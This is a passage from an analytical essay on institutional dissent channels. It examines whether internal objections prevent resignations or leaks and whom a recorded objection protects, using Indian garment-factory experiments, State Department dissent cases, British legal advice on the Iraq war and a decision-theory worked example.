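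The experiments in India support the diversion claim more strongly. For *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice*, Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (2022) worked with Shahi Exports, the country's largest maker of ready-made garments, around its annual pay rise in 2016. Workers had expected a rise about three times as large as the one they got. Just after the rise, the researchers invited a randomly chosen half, approximately, of a sample of 1,871 workers to take a confidential survey about their jobs, wages and supervisors. Outside interviewers told these workers that the firm wanted to know how satisfied they were.

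Over the next five months, workers in the invited group were about 20 per cent less likely to quit at any given time than the others. By the end of November, when 18 per cent of the whole sample had left, the gap between the two groups was about two percentage points. The researchers estimate that the firm would have needed to raise monthly pay by about $30, from an average of about $104, to keep as many people. The effect was mainly among the workers most disappointed by the pay rise. The survey did not make workers who had got what they expected any more likely to stay.

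The managers did not see even a summary of the answers until the study period ended, so they could not have acted on them. The firm also did not give the surveyed workers extra raises or promotions. This is close to the arrangement critics describe, in which disappointed people complain, nobody responds and more of them stay.

The workers may still have stayed because they expected a response, since Adhvaryu and colleagues could not separate the satisfaction of speaking from the hope that the firm would improve things. If hope was the main reason they stayed, the effect might fade or reverse once they realised nothing would change, and five months may be too short to see that. The average effect was also smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when the researchers left personal details such as length of employment out of the analysis, though the stronger effect on disappointed workers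 held up better.

A second trial tested a permanent channel at two Shahi factories near Delhi. In *Sotto Voce*, Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues (2021) describe a service that let workers send anonymous text messages to the personnel department, which had to deal with each case and reply. Anyone could use it, but the researchers randomly chose half of about 7,000 workers for a 45-minute training session and ten reminders. Only about 5 per cent of the trained workers used the service, and almost none of the others did. Yet the trained workers were 10 per cent less likely to quit by the end of the experiment and missed 5 per cent fewer days of work.

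The result for quitting is statistically weak, but it suggests how a little-used channel could matter. About 16 per cent of the untrained workers quit, so a 10 per cent reduction means that training kept roughly 1.6 more workers in every hundred. Only five in a hundred used the service, so if it had affected only them, about a third of them would have had to be people who would otherwise have quit. It is more likely that some workers stayed because they knew they could complain, which supports the idea that the State Department's channel works mainly on people who never use it.

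Personnel staff handled text-service complaints about everything from canteen food to sexual harassment, and the reminders told workers how many cases had been received and resolved. State Department staff get no comparable information about dissent messages. Adhvaryu and colleagues also note that studies of worker representatives on boards and committees have typically found no significant effect on whether people stay, so a channel's design may matter a good deal.

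Managers' willingness to act seems to matter too. *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?* (McClean, Burris and Detert, 2013) used data collected from 136 restaurants at two points in time. Speaking up went with higher or lower turnover depending on whether there were signs that managers were able and willing to make changes. Where they were not, restaurants whose staff spoke up more went on to lose more employees. Managers were not assigned at random, so bad managers may have caused both the complaints and the departures. Still, it is plausible that people become more likely to leave after asking for a change and not getting it.

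These studies support the claim that an invitation to complain can keep some people in their jobs for a while, particularly if they are disappointed and do not yet know whether anyone will act. The evidence is weaker for diplomats than for garment workers, who were mostly unhappy about their own pay and conditions. A diplomat who objects to a war may be content with the job itself, so a more pleasant workplace would not remove the reason for resigning.

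### Does reporting inside an organisation replace reporting outside it?

Most research on public disclosure concerns companies and employees who report suspected wrongdoing. Companies have tried many ways to encourage staff to report it internally. Barnett and Cochran (1994) mention open-door policies, suggestion programmes, ethics boards, ombudsmen and anonymous telephone lines, and say some may work better than others.

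In the early 1990s, almost 300 personnel executives at private companies answered a survey about the effects of such policies. Those whose companies had adopted one reported significantly more internal disclosures afterwards and significantly fewer external ones. This is the most direct evidence that an internal channel can reduce public disclosure.

The executives, however, may not have known about every call to a regulator or journalist, especially anonymous ones, and they had some reason to think well of their own policies. Other things may have changed at the same time. Even if the figures are right, the companies may have fixed the problems, leaving less to disclose, or they may have kept complaints internal that the public needed to hear, which is what critics of dissent channels worry about.

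The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays rewards for tips about financial misconduct, has reported that most of the company insiders it rewarded had first raised their concerns internally. Reporting internally did not keep these people from going outside. However, the figure leaves out everyone who reported internally and then gave up, so it does not show how often an internal report ends the matter. IZA World of Labor, a research service on employment policy, notes that managers sometimes hesitate to set up internal procedures because they fear external reports will follow. These managers evidently doubt that a channel is a reliable safety valve.

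How a company responds to a person's first report may decide whether they make another. Lawyers led by Stephen Kohn studied eight years of retaliation cases under two American laws that protect corporate whistleblowers. Over 90 per cent of the cases began with an internal report, according to PR Newswire's *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024). Kohn's firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the subject. The figure also does not prove that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally, because most people who report anything probably start inside. But a company can turn a private complaint into a court case by punishing the person who made it.

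American whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing, but POGO found that they do not cover many kinds of policy dissent. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints, told POGO that it was "untested" whether the law would protect someone for using a dissent channel. An official who thinks a lawful policy is disastrous therefore has little protection after going public. If such officials keep their objections internal, fear of losing their jobs may explain it better than any comfort they get from the channel.

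The war in Afghanistan offers a rough comparison, because diplomats had a dissent channel and the armed forces did not. In 2019, the Washington Post published a government inspector's interviews with more than 400 officials and others involved in the war. Both senior diplomats and senior military officials had told the inspector they had profound doubts about American goals and the chances of success, but neither group had made these doubts widely known to the public. One army officer, Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Davis, did speak out. In a 2012 magazine article, he accused military leaders of deceiving the public. POGO reports that he got wide press coverage and briefed members of Congress, but that little or nothing changed.

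This comparison is limited, since senior people often had other ways to be heard and the two professions have different customs. Still, few officers with doubts became public critics, even without a channel. The same was true at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In 2009 a review of its New York branch described staff who had seen problems before the financial crisis but kept quiet because they were afraid to contradict their superiors. The reviewers recommended setting up a formal channel. One examiner, Carmen Segarra, did give journalists secret recordings of her colleagues after the branch dismissed her. Most of the evidence from the Federal Reserve suggests that frightened employees without a trusted channel tend to say nothing.

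### Diplomats who objected and then resigned

The best-known protest resignations from the State Department since the channel opened were over Bosnia and Iraq. George Kenney, who worked on Yugoslavia, resigned in August 1992 and publicly criticised the government for doing too little to stop the killing in Bosnia. A year later Marshall Harris, Jon Western and Stephen Walker resigned within a few weeks of each other for similar reasons.

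Before resigning in August 1993, Harris tried to change the policy from inside. That April, he and about a dozen colleagues wrote to Secretary of State Warren Christopher to call for military action, and their letter soon reached the press. The formal steps the other three took before they left are less clear. Objecting directly to Christopher did not stop Harris from resigning, though it may have delayed his departure by a few months while he waited to see whether the letter would work.

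The order of events over Iraq again fits poorly with the diversion claim. Brady Kiesling, John Brown and Ann Wright all used the Dissent Channel before resigning publicly in the weeks around the 2003 invasion. In 1994 the diplomats' association had given Kiesling and several colleagues a prize for their dissent over Bosnia, and he stayed in the Foreign Service for another nine years. The United States did intervene more forcefully in Bosnia in 1995, whereas it went ahead with the invasion of Iraq. His career fits the pattern found in the restaurants, where people who speak up are more likely to stay if their superiors can and will change something. But one career cannot establish that pattern, and he may just have thought Iraq was a worse mistake.

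Elizabeth Shackelford resigned in December 2017 while serving in Nairobi. Her letter to Secretary of State Rex Tillerson, which soon became public, accused the administration of neglecting diplomacy and human rights. By her own account, she had earlier sent a dissent message about American policy in South Sudan, and it changed nothing. That experience probably did not cause her resignation, which came years later under a different president, but it may have helped convince her that another message would be pointless.

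At least five of these eight resigners had objected to senior officials in writing before they left. Recording an objection does not stop everyone from resigning, but people who filed and then stayed do not become famous for it. If even a small fraction of the people who wrote the 404 messages in the department's retired files would otherwise have quit, the channel prevented more resignations than the well-known ones it failed to prevent. Thomas Boyatt stayed and later regretted keeping his dissent in house, but even his case is uncertain, since nothing shows that he would have resigned without the channel.

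A channel might also change when people leave. A diplomat who waits 60 working days for a reply may resign after the decision has taken effect, when a resignation does the principal less damage. Kiesling resigned about three weeks before the invasion of Iraq, early enough for his letter to become part of the public debate. Nobody seems to have studied whether diplomats delay resigning while they wait for an answer, though their letters and interviews might show it.

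### Messages that became public

In June 2016 newspapers obtained a dissent message signed by 51 State Department officials. The officials wanted the United States to threaten or carry out air strikes against the Syrian government, to force it to respect a ceasefire and negotiate. John Kerry, the Secretary of State, met some of them, but President Obama did not adopt their proposal.

A larger protest followed in January 2017, when President Trump barred people from seven mostly Muslim countries from entering the United States. Diplomats passed a draft dissent message from embassy to embassy, and journalists had it before its drafters formally submitted it. About 1,000 people signed within days of the order, equal to around 4 per cent of the department's Foreign Service and Civil Service staff that year. Although the department's ban on reprisals was still in force, White House press secretary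 Sean Spicer said of the signers that "they should either get with the program or they can go", a remark that POGO placed at the head of its report.

In both cases the channel made it easier for staff to dissent publicly. It gave them a recognised form of protest and let them defend collecting signatures as following the rules. It also gave journalists an official document with a striking number of names on it, and a text that hundreds of people have seen is very hard to keep secret. Passing a message around probably also strengthened dissent, as James C. Scott's argument about carnivals would predict.

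The channel may not have caused these public protests. The 1970 Cambodia letter also leaked, before the channel existed, and without a channel the signers of 2017 might have written an open letter. But the messages of 2016 and 2017 show how easily an official outlet can fail to keep large collective protests internal, if that is what the department hoped for in 1971. The channel has been better at keeping memos by one or two people secret, which fewer colleagues see.

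### When staff stop trusting the inside route

In the summer of 2025, staff at two other federal agencies skipped the confidential stage. On 9 June more than 300 current and former employees of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, backed a public letter called the Bethesda Declaration, about 90 of them by name. They objected to cancelled research grants, political interference and the dismissal of colleagues. The title imitated the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 statement against Covid lockdowns that the new NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, had helped to write. He disputed much of the letter but said respectful dissent was productive in science.

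Three weeks later, employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a declaration of dissent that accused the agency's leaders of ignoring scientific evidence and abandoning its mission. The EPA responded much more harshly, putting about 140 signers on leave within days and saying it had no tolerance for career officials who undermined the administration's agenda. It later dismissed several of them and suspended others without pay. Jenna Norton, one of the main organisers of the Bethesda Declaration, was still at work at the NIH that summer, but the NIH put her on leave in November.

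These declarations show that hundreds of government employees will protest openly even when they have a lot to lose. They are weaker evidence about dissent channels. Neither agency is among the six whose channels POGO reviewed, and the signers objected to many things at once, some of which Congress or the courts had more power to change than the agency head did. Many may have wanted a public audience regardless of the internal procedures.

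Still, the episode helps explain how losing trust in an official channel can push some dissent into the open. Some of POGO's interviewees already saw internal channels as traps that help managers identify disloyal employees. For someone who believes that, a confidential memo carries much of the risk of a public letter with none of its advantages. A public letter can bring allies, press attention and other signers, who make it harder to single anyone out.

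When staff don't trust internal channels, more of their dissent probably ends in silence than in public protest. The people best placed to sign a public letter are those who have savings, are close to retirement or have colleagues willing to sign with them. Others will keep quiet, as New York Federal Reserve staff did and as research on pseudo-voice would suggest. A 2013 survey found that only a third of Federal Reserve employees thought it was safe to speak up and challenge things constructively, but no wave of public protest followed.

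The consequences for the first people who go public influence what other dissenters do. After July 2025, an EPA scientist who disagreed with a decision could see that signing an open letter might lead to suspension or dismissal. Leaking anonymously or saying nothing would have looked safer. Leaders who punish open dissent may receive fewer public letters afterwards, but they cannot tell from this whether their staff now agree with them.

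## Whom does an objection on file protect?

Critics of dissent channels say that one recorded objection can protect both the official who wrote it and the principal who overruled it from blame. But it protects them only if other people accept "I objected" and "we heard every view" as excuses, and there are good reasons not to.

### Two weak excuses

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) asked how anyone can blame a particular official for a policy to which many officials contributed. (He is not the James Thomson who wrote about Vietnam.) He called this the problem of many hands, and he disliked the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) complains that blaming only the organisation makes its members all equally guilty or all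 equally innocent, even if some fought the policy and others pushed it through.

Thompson prefers to judge individuals, and holds officials responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

An official who objects still meets both criteria for responsibility. Someone who objects to an order and then drafts it has still helped produce it. The official may reply that a colleague would have drafted it otherwise, but Thompson points out that everyone else in the building could say the same, which would leave nobody responsible. An objector also cannot plead ignorance, because the memo proves that its author saw the problem. Thompson thinks officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their choices. Resigning is expensive, but most civil servants can do it.

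The objection still matters. Thompson allows for degrees of responsibility and wants critics to specify what they blame each person for. An adviser who argued against an invasion and later tidied up a press statement about it is more to blame for the statement than for the invasion. An adviser who said nothing did less than the first to prevent either.

The leader's excuse is harder to defend. On Thompson's account, ignorance excuses leaders only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so inviting objections helps a leader avoid blame for being uninformed. But a leader who has read the warning can no longer plead ignorance, and can only argue that they weighed it and had good reasons for rejecting it. The reply to the objection might show this, but the objection itself cannot.

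*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues that Thompson was too quick to conclude that individual responsibility is hard to establish when people act together. If that is right, both excuses are even weaker.

These arguments concern what people ought to accept, but a memo may still protect its author's reputation. In another essay, *The Responsibility of Advisers*, Thompson (2010) recalls that when a Chinese emperor's decisions went wrong, his ministers could reportedly expect to be mutilated or pickled in brine. Advisers now face milder consequences. Michael Wood, who objected to the invasion of Iraq as the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, had to answer questions in public seven years later.

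### The Foreign Office lawyers and Iraq

In November 2002 the UN Security Council passed resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to meet its disarmament obligations. The wording was ambiguous about what would happen if Iraq failed. Wood thought the Council would have to decide again before anyone could lawfully use force. His deputy, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, later told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), an official investigation chaired by Sir John Chilcot, that all the Foreign Office lawyers dealing with the matter agreed with him.

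Wood had already put unwelcome advice on paper. In October 2002 Jack Straw, the Foreign Secretary, urgently asked him what the consequences would be if Britain used force without legal authority. Wood answered the same day that doing so would breach the code of conduct for ministers and damage the country's standing. He told the Iraq Inquiry (2010) that the paper went to the prime minister's office, which responded, "Why has this been put in writing?", though he was speaking from memory and said he would have to check. If he was right, somebody close to Tony Blair saw the record as a danger, which does not fit the claim that principals welcome objections because they make a decision look careful.

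The main exchange came in January 2003. On the 23rd, Straw told the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, that Britain would be "ok if we tried and failed" to get a second resolution, as it had been over Kosovo. Wood read the record of the meeting and wrote to Straw's office the next day that Kosovo was no precedent, that Britain could not lawfully use force without a further decision by the Council, and that doing so would amount to the crime of aggression. The documents appear in the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*.

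The two men then had a meeting that Wood remembered as very amicable, and on 29 January Straw wrote, "I note your advice, but I do not accept it." He explained that as Home Secretary he had often received firm legal advice on questions that turned out to be open to honest disagreement. He thought international law was even less certain because no court could settle a dispute like this one. Wood drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of a court, telling the Inquiry that a government should be more scrupulous when nobody will test its reading of the law afterwards.

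Straw sent a copy of his reply to Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General, whose opinion would decide the government's legal position. Goldsmith wrote back that a government lawyer who believes a course of action is unlawful has a "right and duty to say so", but he did not say who was right about Iraq. He had told the prime minister's office in November that he was not at all optimistic, but when he was formally asked for advice in December, he was told not to respond immediately. On 7 March he finally advised that a second resolution would be the safest course, although a "reasonable case" could be made without one. Six days later, the week before the invasion began, he decided that the "better view" was that force would be lawful.

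### What staying protected

Wood stayed, and on 16 March he spent most of the day at the Attorney General's office with other lawyers preparing the government's public case. In his view, the lawyers were by then presenting a decision rather than advising on one. He remembered being "more or less on the sidelines", because everyone knew his views. He thought he had probably suggested editorial changes. He also took the longer of two papers back to the Foreign Office for typing and sent it to Straw.

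Wood told the Inquiry that he did not resign because conscience was an individual matter, he had not had to defend the decision personally at any length, and a wave of resignations would have disrupted the legal office even more. He also said that officials had to act on the Attorney General's view once he had given it. By Thompson's criteria, Wood shares some responsibility for the public case, though probably not much if his memory of the day is accurate. His minutes cannot excuse his work on it, but they show that he warned the minister he advised while the decision was still open.

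The record did protect his reputation. The Inquiry found that his advice was fully consistent with what Goldsmith had said earlier, and that Foreign Office lawyers had a duty to warn ministers of legal risks. But the record also exposed him to an awkward question that a lawyer who had told Straw the war was legal would not have faced. Baroness Prashar, a member of the Inquiry, asked why he had not considered leaving when Wilmshurst, who had given similar advice, felt that she must. Wood said he had been expecting the question.

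Straw also found the file useful. He told the Inquiry that he had read the advice with great care, "so much so" that he thought he owed Wood a formal written response. He thus used his written rejection of the advice as evidence that he had considered it. He also pointed out that Wood's December letter to the Attorney General had set out two readings of the resolution, which he thought contradicted the certainty of the January minute. Wood explained that, in what seems to have been the same letter, he had left the matter open because the office had made clear he should. An official who follows instructions to write neutrally may later appear to have been undecided.

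In fairness to Straw, Wood did not have the final word on the law and never claimed to. He said that neither his view nor Straw's really mattered, because everyone was waiting for Goldsmith's, and that the exchange was in a way "a bit of a game". He also believed that the government would not have gone to war if Goldsmith had advised against it. If so, Wood's objection went to someone who could disregard it, while Goldsmith, whose objection might have stopped the war, did not have to give a formal opinion until very late. Wilmshurst told the Inquiry that ministers had treated Goldsmith's opinion as an impediment to get over. She thought that by March he could hardly have called the war unlawful without handing Saddam Hussein a propaganda victory.

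The government could not truthfully claim that everyone who shared in the decision had heard every view. When the Cabinet met on 17 March, it received the text of Goldsmith's short public statement but not his advice of 7 March, which set out the conflicting arguments. The Inquiry concluded that the Cabinet should have received that advice.

### What leaving protected

Wilmshurst began to consider leaving when she saw the advice of 7 March. On the 18th she wrote to Wood that she could not agree the war was lawful. She asked for early retirement or, if that was not possible, for the letter to be treated as her resignation. She accepted that civil servants have to implement decisions, but told the Inquiry that they also have the right to leave if they don't want to. Her work included international negotiations on the crime of aggression, where she would have had to defend the government's position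 even if she had recorded her objection in a memo. Leaving spared her that, but it ended a career she had begun in 1974.

Her resignation did not stop the invasion, which was only two days away. It had more effect in 2005. The Guardian printed parts of the letter that February, and in March the Foreign Office released it under the Freedom of Information Act, leaving out two sentences. In the House of Lords, ministers said that these sentences concerned confidential legal advice (Hansard, *Iraq*, 2005). Channel 4 News obtained them anyway. The full text, reprinted in *Wilmshurst Resignation Letter* (Wilmshurst, 2005), shows why the government preferred to withhold them. She had written that her view matched the advice her office had consistently given, and also the view that Goldsmith had led the lawyers to believe he held before 7 March.

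Lord Howell, speaking for the opposition in the Lords, said this showed very clearly that Goldsmith had changed his assessment. The Independent noted that Wilmshurst was evidently not the only Foreign Office lawyer who had thought the invasion illegal. Geoffrey Bindman wrote in *Tony Blair and the Iraq war* that the letter had increased the pressure to publish Goldsmith's advice. The government published the advice the next month, after parts had leaked.

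One paragraph by someone who had left revealed the view shared by the colleagues who stayed, almost five years before anyone outside government could read Wood's minutes. Officials declassified the minutes on the morning of his hearing, and History News Network's *Iraq inquiry* reports that he needed a later Attorney General's permission to disclose his advice at all.

Ministers nevertheless made even Wilmshurst's resignation look like part of an orderly process. The government told Parliament that, given the difference of views, she had taken "an honourable course" in accordance with the Civil Service Code. The statement was gracious and probably sincere, but it also shifted attention from whether she had been right to whether she had behaved well.

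### Complaint procedures as a legal defence

Straw and Wood had to persuade an inquiry that the file counted in their favour. American employers can get more definite protection, because courts treat a complaints procedure as part of a legal defence.

In June 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* on when an employer is liable for a supervisor's sexual harassment of an employee. If the harassment leads to a tangible penalty, such as dismissal or demotion, the employer is liable. If it does not, the employer can escape liability by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities the employer provided. A complaints procedure can help the employer prove both points.

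Kimberly Ellerth knew that her company had a policy against harassment, but she did not report the manager who harassed her. The Court sent her case back so that the company could try the new defence. Beth Ann Faragher, a lifeguard, won because the city had never given its policy to its beach staff and so could not claim to have taken reasonable care.

Under these rules, an employer's defence is often strongest when it has a complaint procedure that the victim has not used. Once someone complains, the employer knows about the problem and has to show that it responded properly. The employer is therefore protected largely by the lack of a complaint, whereas critics of dissent channels usually assume that the recorded objection provides the protection. In 2016, a task force at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, reported that about three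 in four people who experience harassment never raise it with a supervisor, manager or union representative.

In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), the sociologists Lauren Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger argued that personnel specialists recommended complaint procedures as protection against discrimination lawsuits before the courts had given them much reason to. After employers adopted the procedures, judges saw hearings and appeals that resembled their own and increasingly accepted them as signs of fair treatment. Widespread adoption therefore gave the procedures the legal value that the specialists had claimed for them.

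Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016) extends the argument to other anti-discrimination policies. She found that judges often took the existence of a policy as evidence that an employer treated people fairly, without looking closely at whether it worked. This resembles Meyer and Rowan's theory that organisations adopt procedures to look legitimate, except that here a court can accept that appearance as a defence.

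A procedure that protects the employer could also help its employees. Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev tested this in *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), using data on 805 American companies over 32 years. They reasoned that because women often quit after being harassed, a programme that reduced harassment should be followed by a rise in the number of women managers. That number generally fell after companies introduced harassment grievance procedures, but it rose after they trained managers to notice trouble and intervene.

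The number of women managers is an indirect measure of harassment, and some companies may have introduced procedures because they were already in trouble. Programmes also tended to do better in workplaces where more managers were women. Still, the evidence does not support the assumption that a complaints procedure generally works just because it exists. Dobbin and Kalev link the procedures' poor results to surveys in which people who complained often suffered retaliation and were seldom satisfied with the outcome.

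In a later essay, Thompson argues that people who know an organisation's structure is causing harm, and have the power to change it, can be responsible for the harm if they don't. An employer that learns its complainants are losing their jobs but keeps the procedure for its legal value would fit that description.

Government dissent channels give their principals no comparable defence in court. The protection they offer is political, so it lasts only as long as legislators, journalists and voters accept that a policy had a fair hearing.

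### Objections that came back

In early 2003 a Pentagon working group was reviewing methods for interrogating prisoners in the war on terrorism. It had to follow a Justice Department opinion that gave interrogators wide latitude. In February and March, senior uniformed lawyers from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps objected in writing. Major General Jack Rives of the Air Force warned that some of the more extreme techniques appeared to violate American criminal and military law. He also thought interrogators and their commanders could face prosecution abroad.

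The group's final report kept the Justice Department's reasoning, and the military lawyers did not get to see the report before it was finished. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, then approved 24 of the 35 techniques the group had considered. The lawyers may deserve some of the credit for the shorter list. At that point the file seemed to protect the Pentagon well, because the Pentagon could say it had consulted its own military lawyers.

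In July 2005, while the Senate was debating the treatment of prisoners, Lindsey Graham placed declassified copies of the memos in the Congressional Record. Graham, a Republican senator and reserve military lawyer, had pressed for the memos. Supporters of stricter rules could now show that the military's own lawyers had warned against the policy before the public knew about it. In October the Senate voted 90 to 9 to ban cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners, despite a presidential veto threat. The photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison and the advocacy of John McCain, a former prisoner of war, probably influenced more votes than the memos did. But the memos made it difficult to dismiss the critics as people who knew nothing about war.

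They also helped separate the people who had objected from those who had overruled them. William Haynes, the Pentagon's top civilian lawyer, had been responsible for the working group. President Bush nominated him to a federal appeals court, but he never got the seat, largely because senators objected to his part in interrogation policy.

Someone in the same administration seems to have come to worry about such files. In February 2006 Philip Zelikow, a senior adviser to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, wrote a memo disputing the Justice Department's view that the CIA's harshest interrogation methods did not violate a ban on cruel treatment. In 2009 he told a Senate subcommittee he had heard that his superiors' counterparts elsewhere in government did not consider the memo appropriate for further discussion, and that copies should be collected and destroyed. He has blamed the White House,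 but his account of the order is second-hand.

At least one copy survived in the State Department's files, and the department released it in 2012 after requests from the National Security Archive and a journalist. If Zelikow's account is right, the people who wanted the copies back did not think a record of having heard him would protect them. They presumably saw it as evidence that someone senior had told them the programme might be illegal. This kind of exposure is fragile, though, because the attempt to destroy the copies would have worked if the State Department had been more thorough.

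### Who holds the file, and when others can read it

The same memo can therefore protect the principal at one time and be used as evidence against them at another. Much depends on whether someone outside the principal's control has a copy and can read it before everything has been decided.

| Objection | Written | Outsiders could read it | Situation by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyatt's Cyprus memorandum | August 1974 | More than 30 years later | The officials responsible had long since left office |
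| Military lawyers' memos | February–March 2003 | July 2005 | The Senate was debating the treatment of prisoners |
| Wilmshurst's letter | March 2003 | March 2005 | A general election was six weeks away |
| Wood's minutes on Iraq | October 2002–January 2003 | January 2010 | Blair had resigned and British combat operations had ended |
| Zelikow's memo | February 2006 | April 2012 | The Bush administration had been out of office for three years |

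The two documents that came out within about two years became part of a current political dispute, while the others mostly affected reputations. Five well-known cases cannot establish a rule, especially since the early disclosures happened partly because someone saw a use for them. But the pattern makes sense, because a principal who expects to leave office before the file opens gets the cover it provides and may never suffer much from its release.

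Graham got the actual memos, with their authors' names and ranks. Three decades earlier, a House committee had settled for a composite that blended Thomas Boyatt's memorandum with other people's views, so Kissinger kept control of the evidence while appearing to share it. The State Department's 25-year rule gives its leaders similar control. It could keep the dissent messages American diplomats sent about Iraq in 2003 secret until 2028.

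While a file is closed, it protects the principal more than the officials. The principal can tell the public that officials gave their advice, and even hint at what it was, but the officials usually cannot correct the impression. In Canada in 2010, for example, the government replaced a compulsory census questionnaire with a voluntary survey, and a minister suggested that the national statistics agency was comfortable with the change. Munir Sheikh, who ran the agency, resigned. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he accepted that the government had the right to decide and that officials should loyally carry out lawful decisions. But people had begun to doubt what advice his agency had given, and he felt he could not lead an agency whose reputation had suffered.

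Few officials are in a position to correct the record this way. Ned Franks, a Canadian scholar of parliament, said in evidence published on openparliament.ca that if senior public servants had to resign every time someone misrepresented their advice, the country would soon run out of competent ones with the courage to disagree with ministers.

Even people who can read the file in time may decide not to use it against anyone. Thompson describes how the 9/11 Commission interviewed hundreds of people and saw top-secret documents but chose not to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart.

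## What must be true for an objection to affect a decision?

An objection can improve a decision only if it could lead the principal to choose differently, whatever it later does for people's reputations. Economists call this benefit the value of information, which is how much better someone can expect to do with a piece of advice than without it. Advice that doesn't change the principal's choice is worth nothing by this measure, even if it is true and well argued.

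### A worked example

Suppose a minister thinks a policy has a 70 per cent chance of being good, which would be worth 10 points to the country, and a 30 per cent chance of being bad, which would be worth −15. Stopping it is worth 0. Going ahead is worth 2.5 on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15), so without advice she goes ahead.

Her adviser can't be certain either, but objects to 80 per cent of bad policies and 20 per cent of good ones. Out of 100 policies like this one, the adviser would object to 24 of the 30 bad ones and 14 of the 70 good ones. If the minister drops every policy the adviser objects to, she avoids 24 failures, which would have lost 360 points, and gives up 14 successes, which would have gained 140. The net gain is 220 points, or 2.2 per policy, which raises her expected result from 2.5 points per policy without advice to 4.7.

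The adviser in this example is wrong in 14 of 38 objections, yet the minister still does best to heed every one. A dissent channel can therefore be valuable even if many of its messages are mistaken. The fact that past dissenters were sometimes wrong, as Thomas Boyatt was about some things in Cyprus, is a weak argument against listening to them.

An objection raises the chance that the policy is bad from 30 to 63 per cent. The minister should stop the policy once that chance passes 40 per cent, where the expected gain and loss are equal. An objection that raised it only to 35 per cent would be informative but would not change her decision. Her starting confidence also matters. If she had begun 90 per cent sure that the policy was good, the same objection would raise the chance that it was bad to only 31 per cent, and she would carry on.

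### How the value falls to zero

Small changes to the example make the objection worthless. First, suppose the adviser objects to good and bad policies equally often. An objection then leaves the chance of failure at 30 per cent, and going ahead is still worth 2.5. An official doubter such as George Ball was in this position if his colleagues were right that he would have objected whatever the facts.

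An objection can also come too late to change the decision. Suppose work has begun, and cancelling contracts and breaking promises would now cost 6. Money already spent doesn't count, because the minister can't get it back either way. After an objection, going ahead costs 5.8 on average, slightly less than 6, so she still goes ahead. Joseph Cassidy's memo on Iraq seems to have come too late in this way.

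Finally, the minister may not suffer the full harm of a failure. If she loses only 4 from a bad policy, because she will have left office or can blame someone else, going ahead after an objection is worth 1.2 to her. The country would still gain 2.2 if she heeded the adviser, but she has no personal reason to do so. The corresponding ritual is a consultation she holds only for the record.

| Situation | Going ahead after an objection | Stopping | Value of heeding the objection |
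|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | −5.8 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Adviser objects equally often to good and bad policies | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopping costs 6 | −5.8 | −6 | 0 |
| Minister loses only 4 from failure | 1.2 | 0 | 0 to her, 2.2 to the country |

A minister who ignores a late objection may be acting in good faith and making the right choice. The fault lies with whoever arranged to hear objections so late. The minister who loses only 4 is more troubling, because the channel can put her in that position. If a file showing that she consulted everyone protects her from most of the blame, she has less to lose personally if the decision fails, and so less reason to act on what the file contains. In principle, then, this protection can turn a useful procedure into a formality.

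A late objection can still be useful if the objector asks for something cheaper than cancellation. Suppose a safeguard costs 3 and would halve the loss from a failure. Without a warning, it isn't worth buying because it saves only 2.25 on average. After an objection it saves 4.7, so the minister should buy it, and the objection is worth about 0.7 per policy even though she goes ahead with the policy. This may be one reason the State Department channel's known successes are mostly modest, like the road signs in Panama or the exceptions to the rule on United Nations spending.

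Organisations can also try to make objections more reliable. Argyres and Mui use a mathematical model in *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent* to argue that "logic-based and balanced" rules for debate can encourage informative dissent while limiting opportunistic dissent. In the worked example, rules that halved the adviser's mistaken objections would raise the channel's value from 2.2 to 2.9. But if those rules also made objecting so laborious that the adviser opposed only half of the bad policies, the value would fall to about 1.6, and the organisation would have done better with looser rules.

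### Why a threat can help

The example also shows when dissenters need the threat to resign, which Albert Hirschman considered their strongest weapon. A minister who loses only 4 from failure expects to gain 1.2 by overruling the adviser. If the embarrassment of the adviser's resignation would outweigh that gain, she will stop the policy. If the minister bears the whole loss, the adviser doesn't need to threaten resignation, because the information alone is enough to change her mind.

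But a threat works whether or not the objector is right. An adviser who objects to good and bad policies equally often could also stop them by threatening enough damage, and the country would lose 2.5 each time. Threats may still reveal how confident an objector is, since few people will risk their careers over a mild doubt.

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a formal model. In its basic form, a government has taken a benefit away from a citizen, who can leave, accept the loss or complain at some cost. If the citizen complains, the government either restores the benefit or ignores the complaint, in which case the citizen chooses whether to leave or stay.

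The government's response to a complaint depends on what it expects the citizen to do if it refuses. It returns the benefit it took only if the citizen would be better off leaving than staying without the benefit, and only if the government values the citizen's loyalty more than the benefit. If either condition fails, complaining won't change the outcome, and a citizen who foresees this won't take the trouble to complain.

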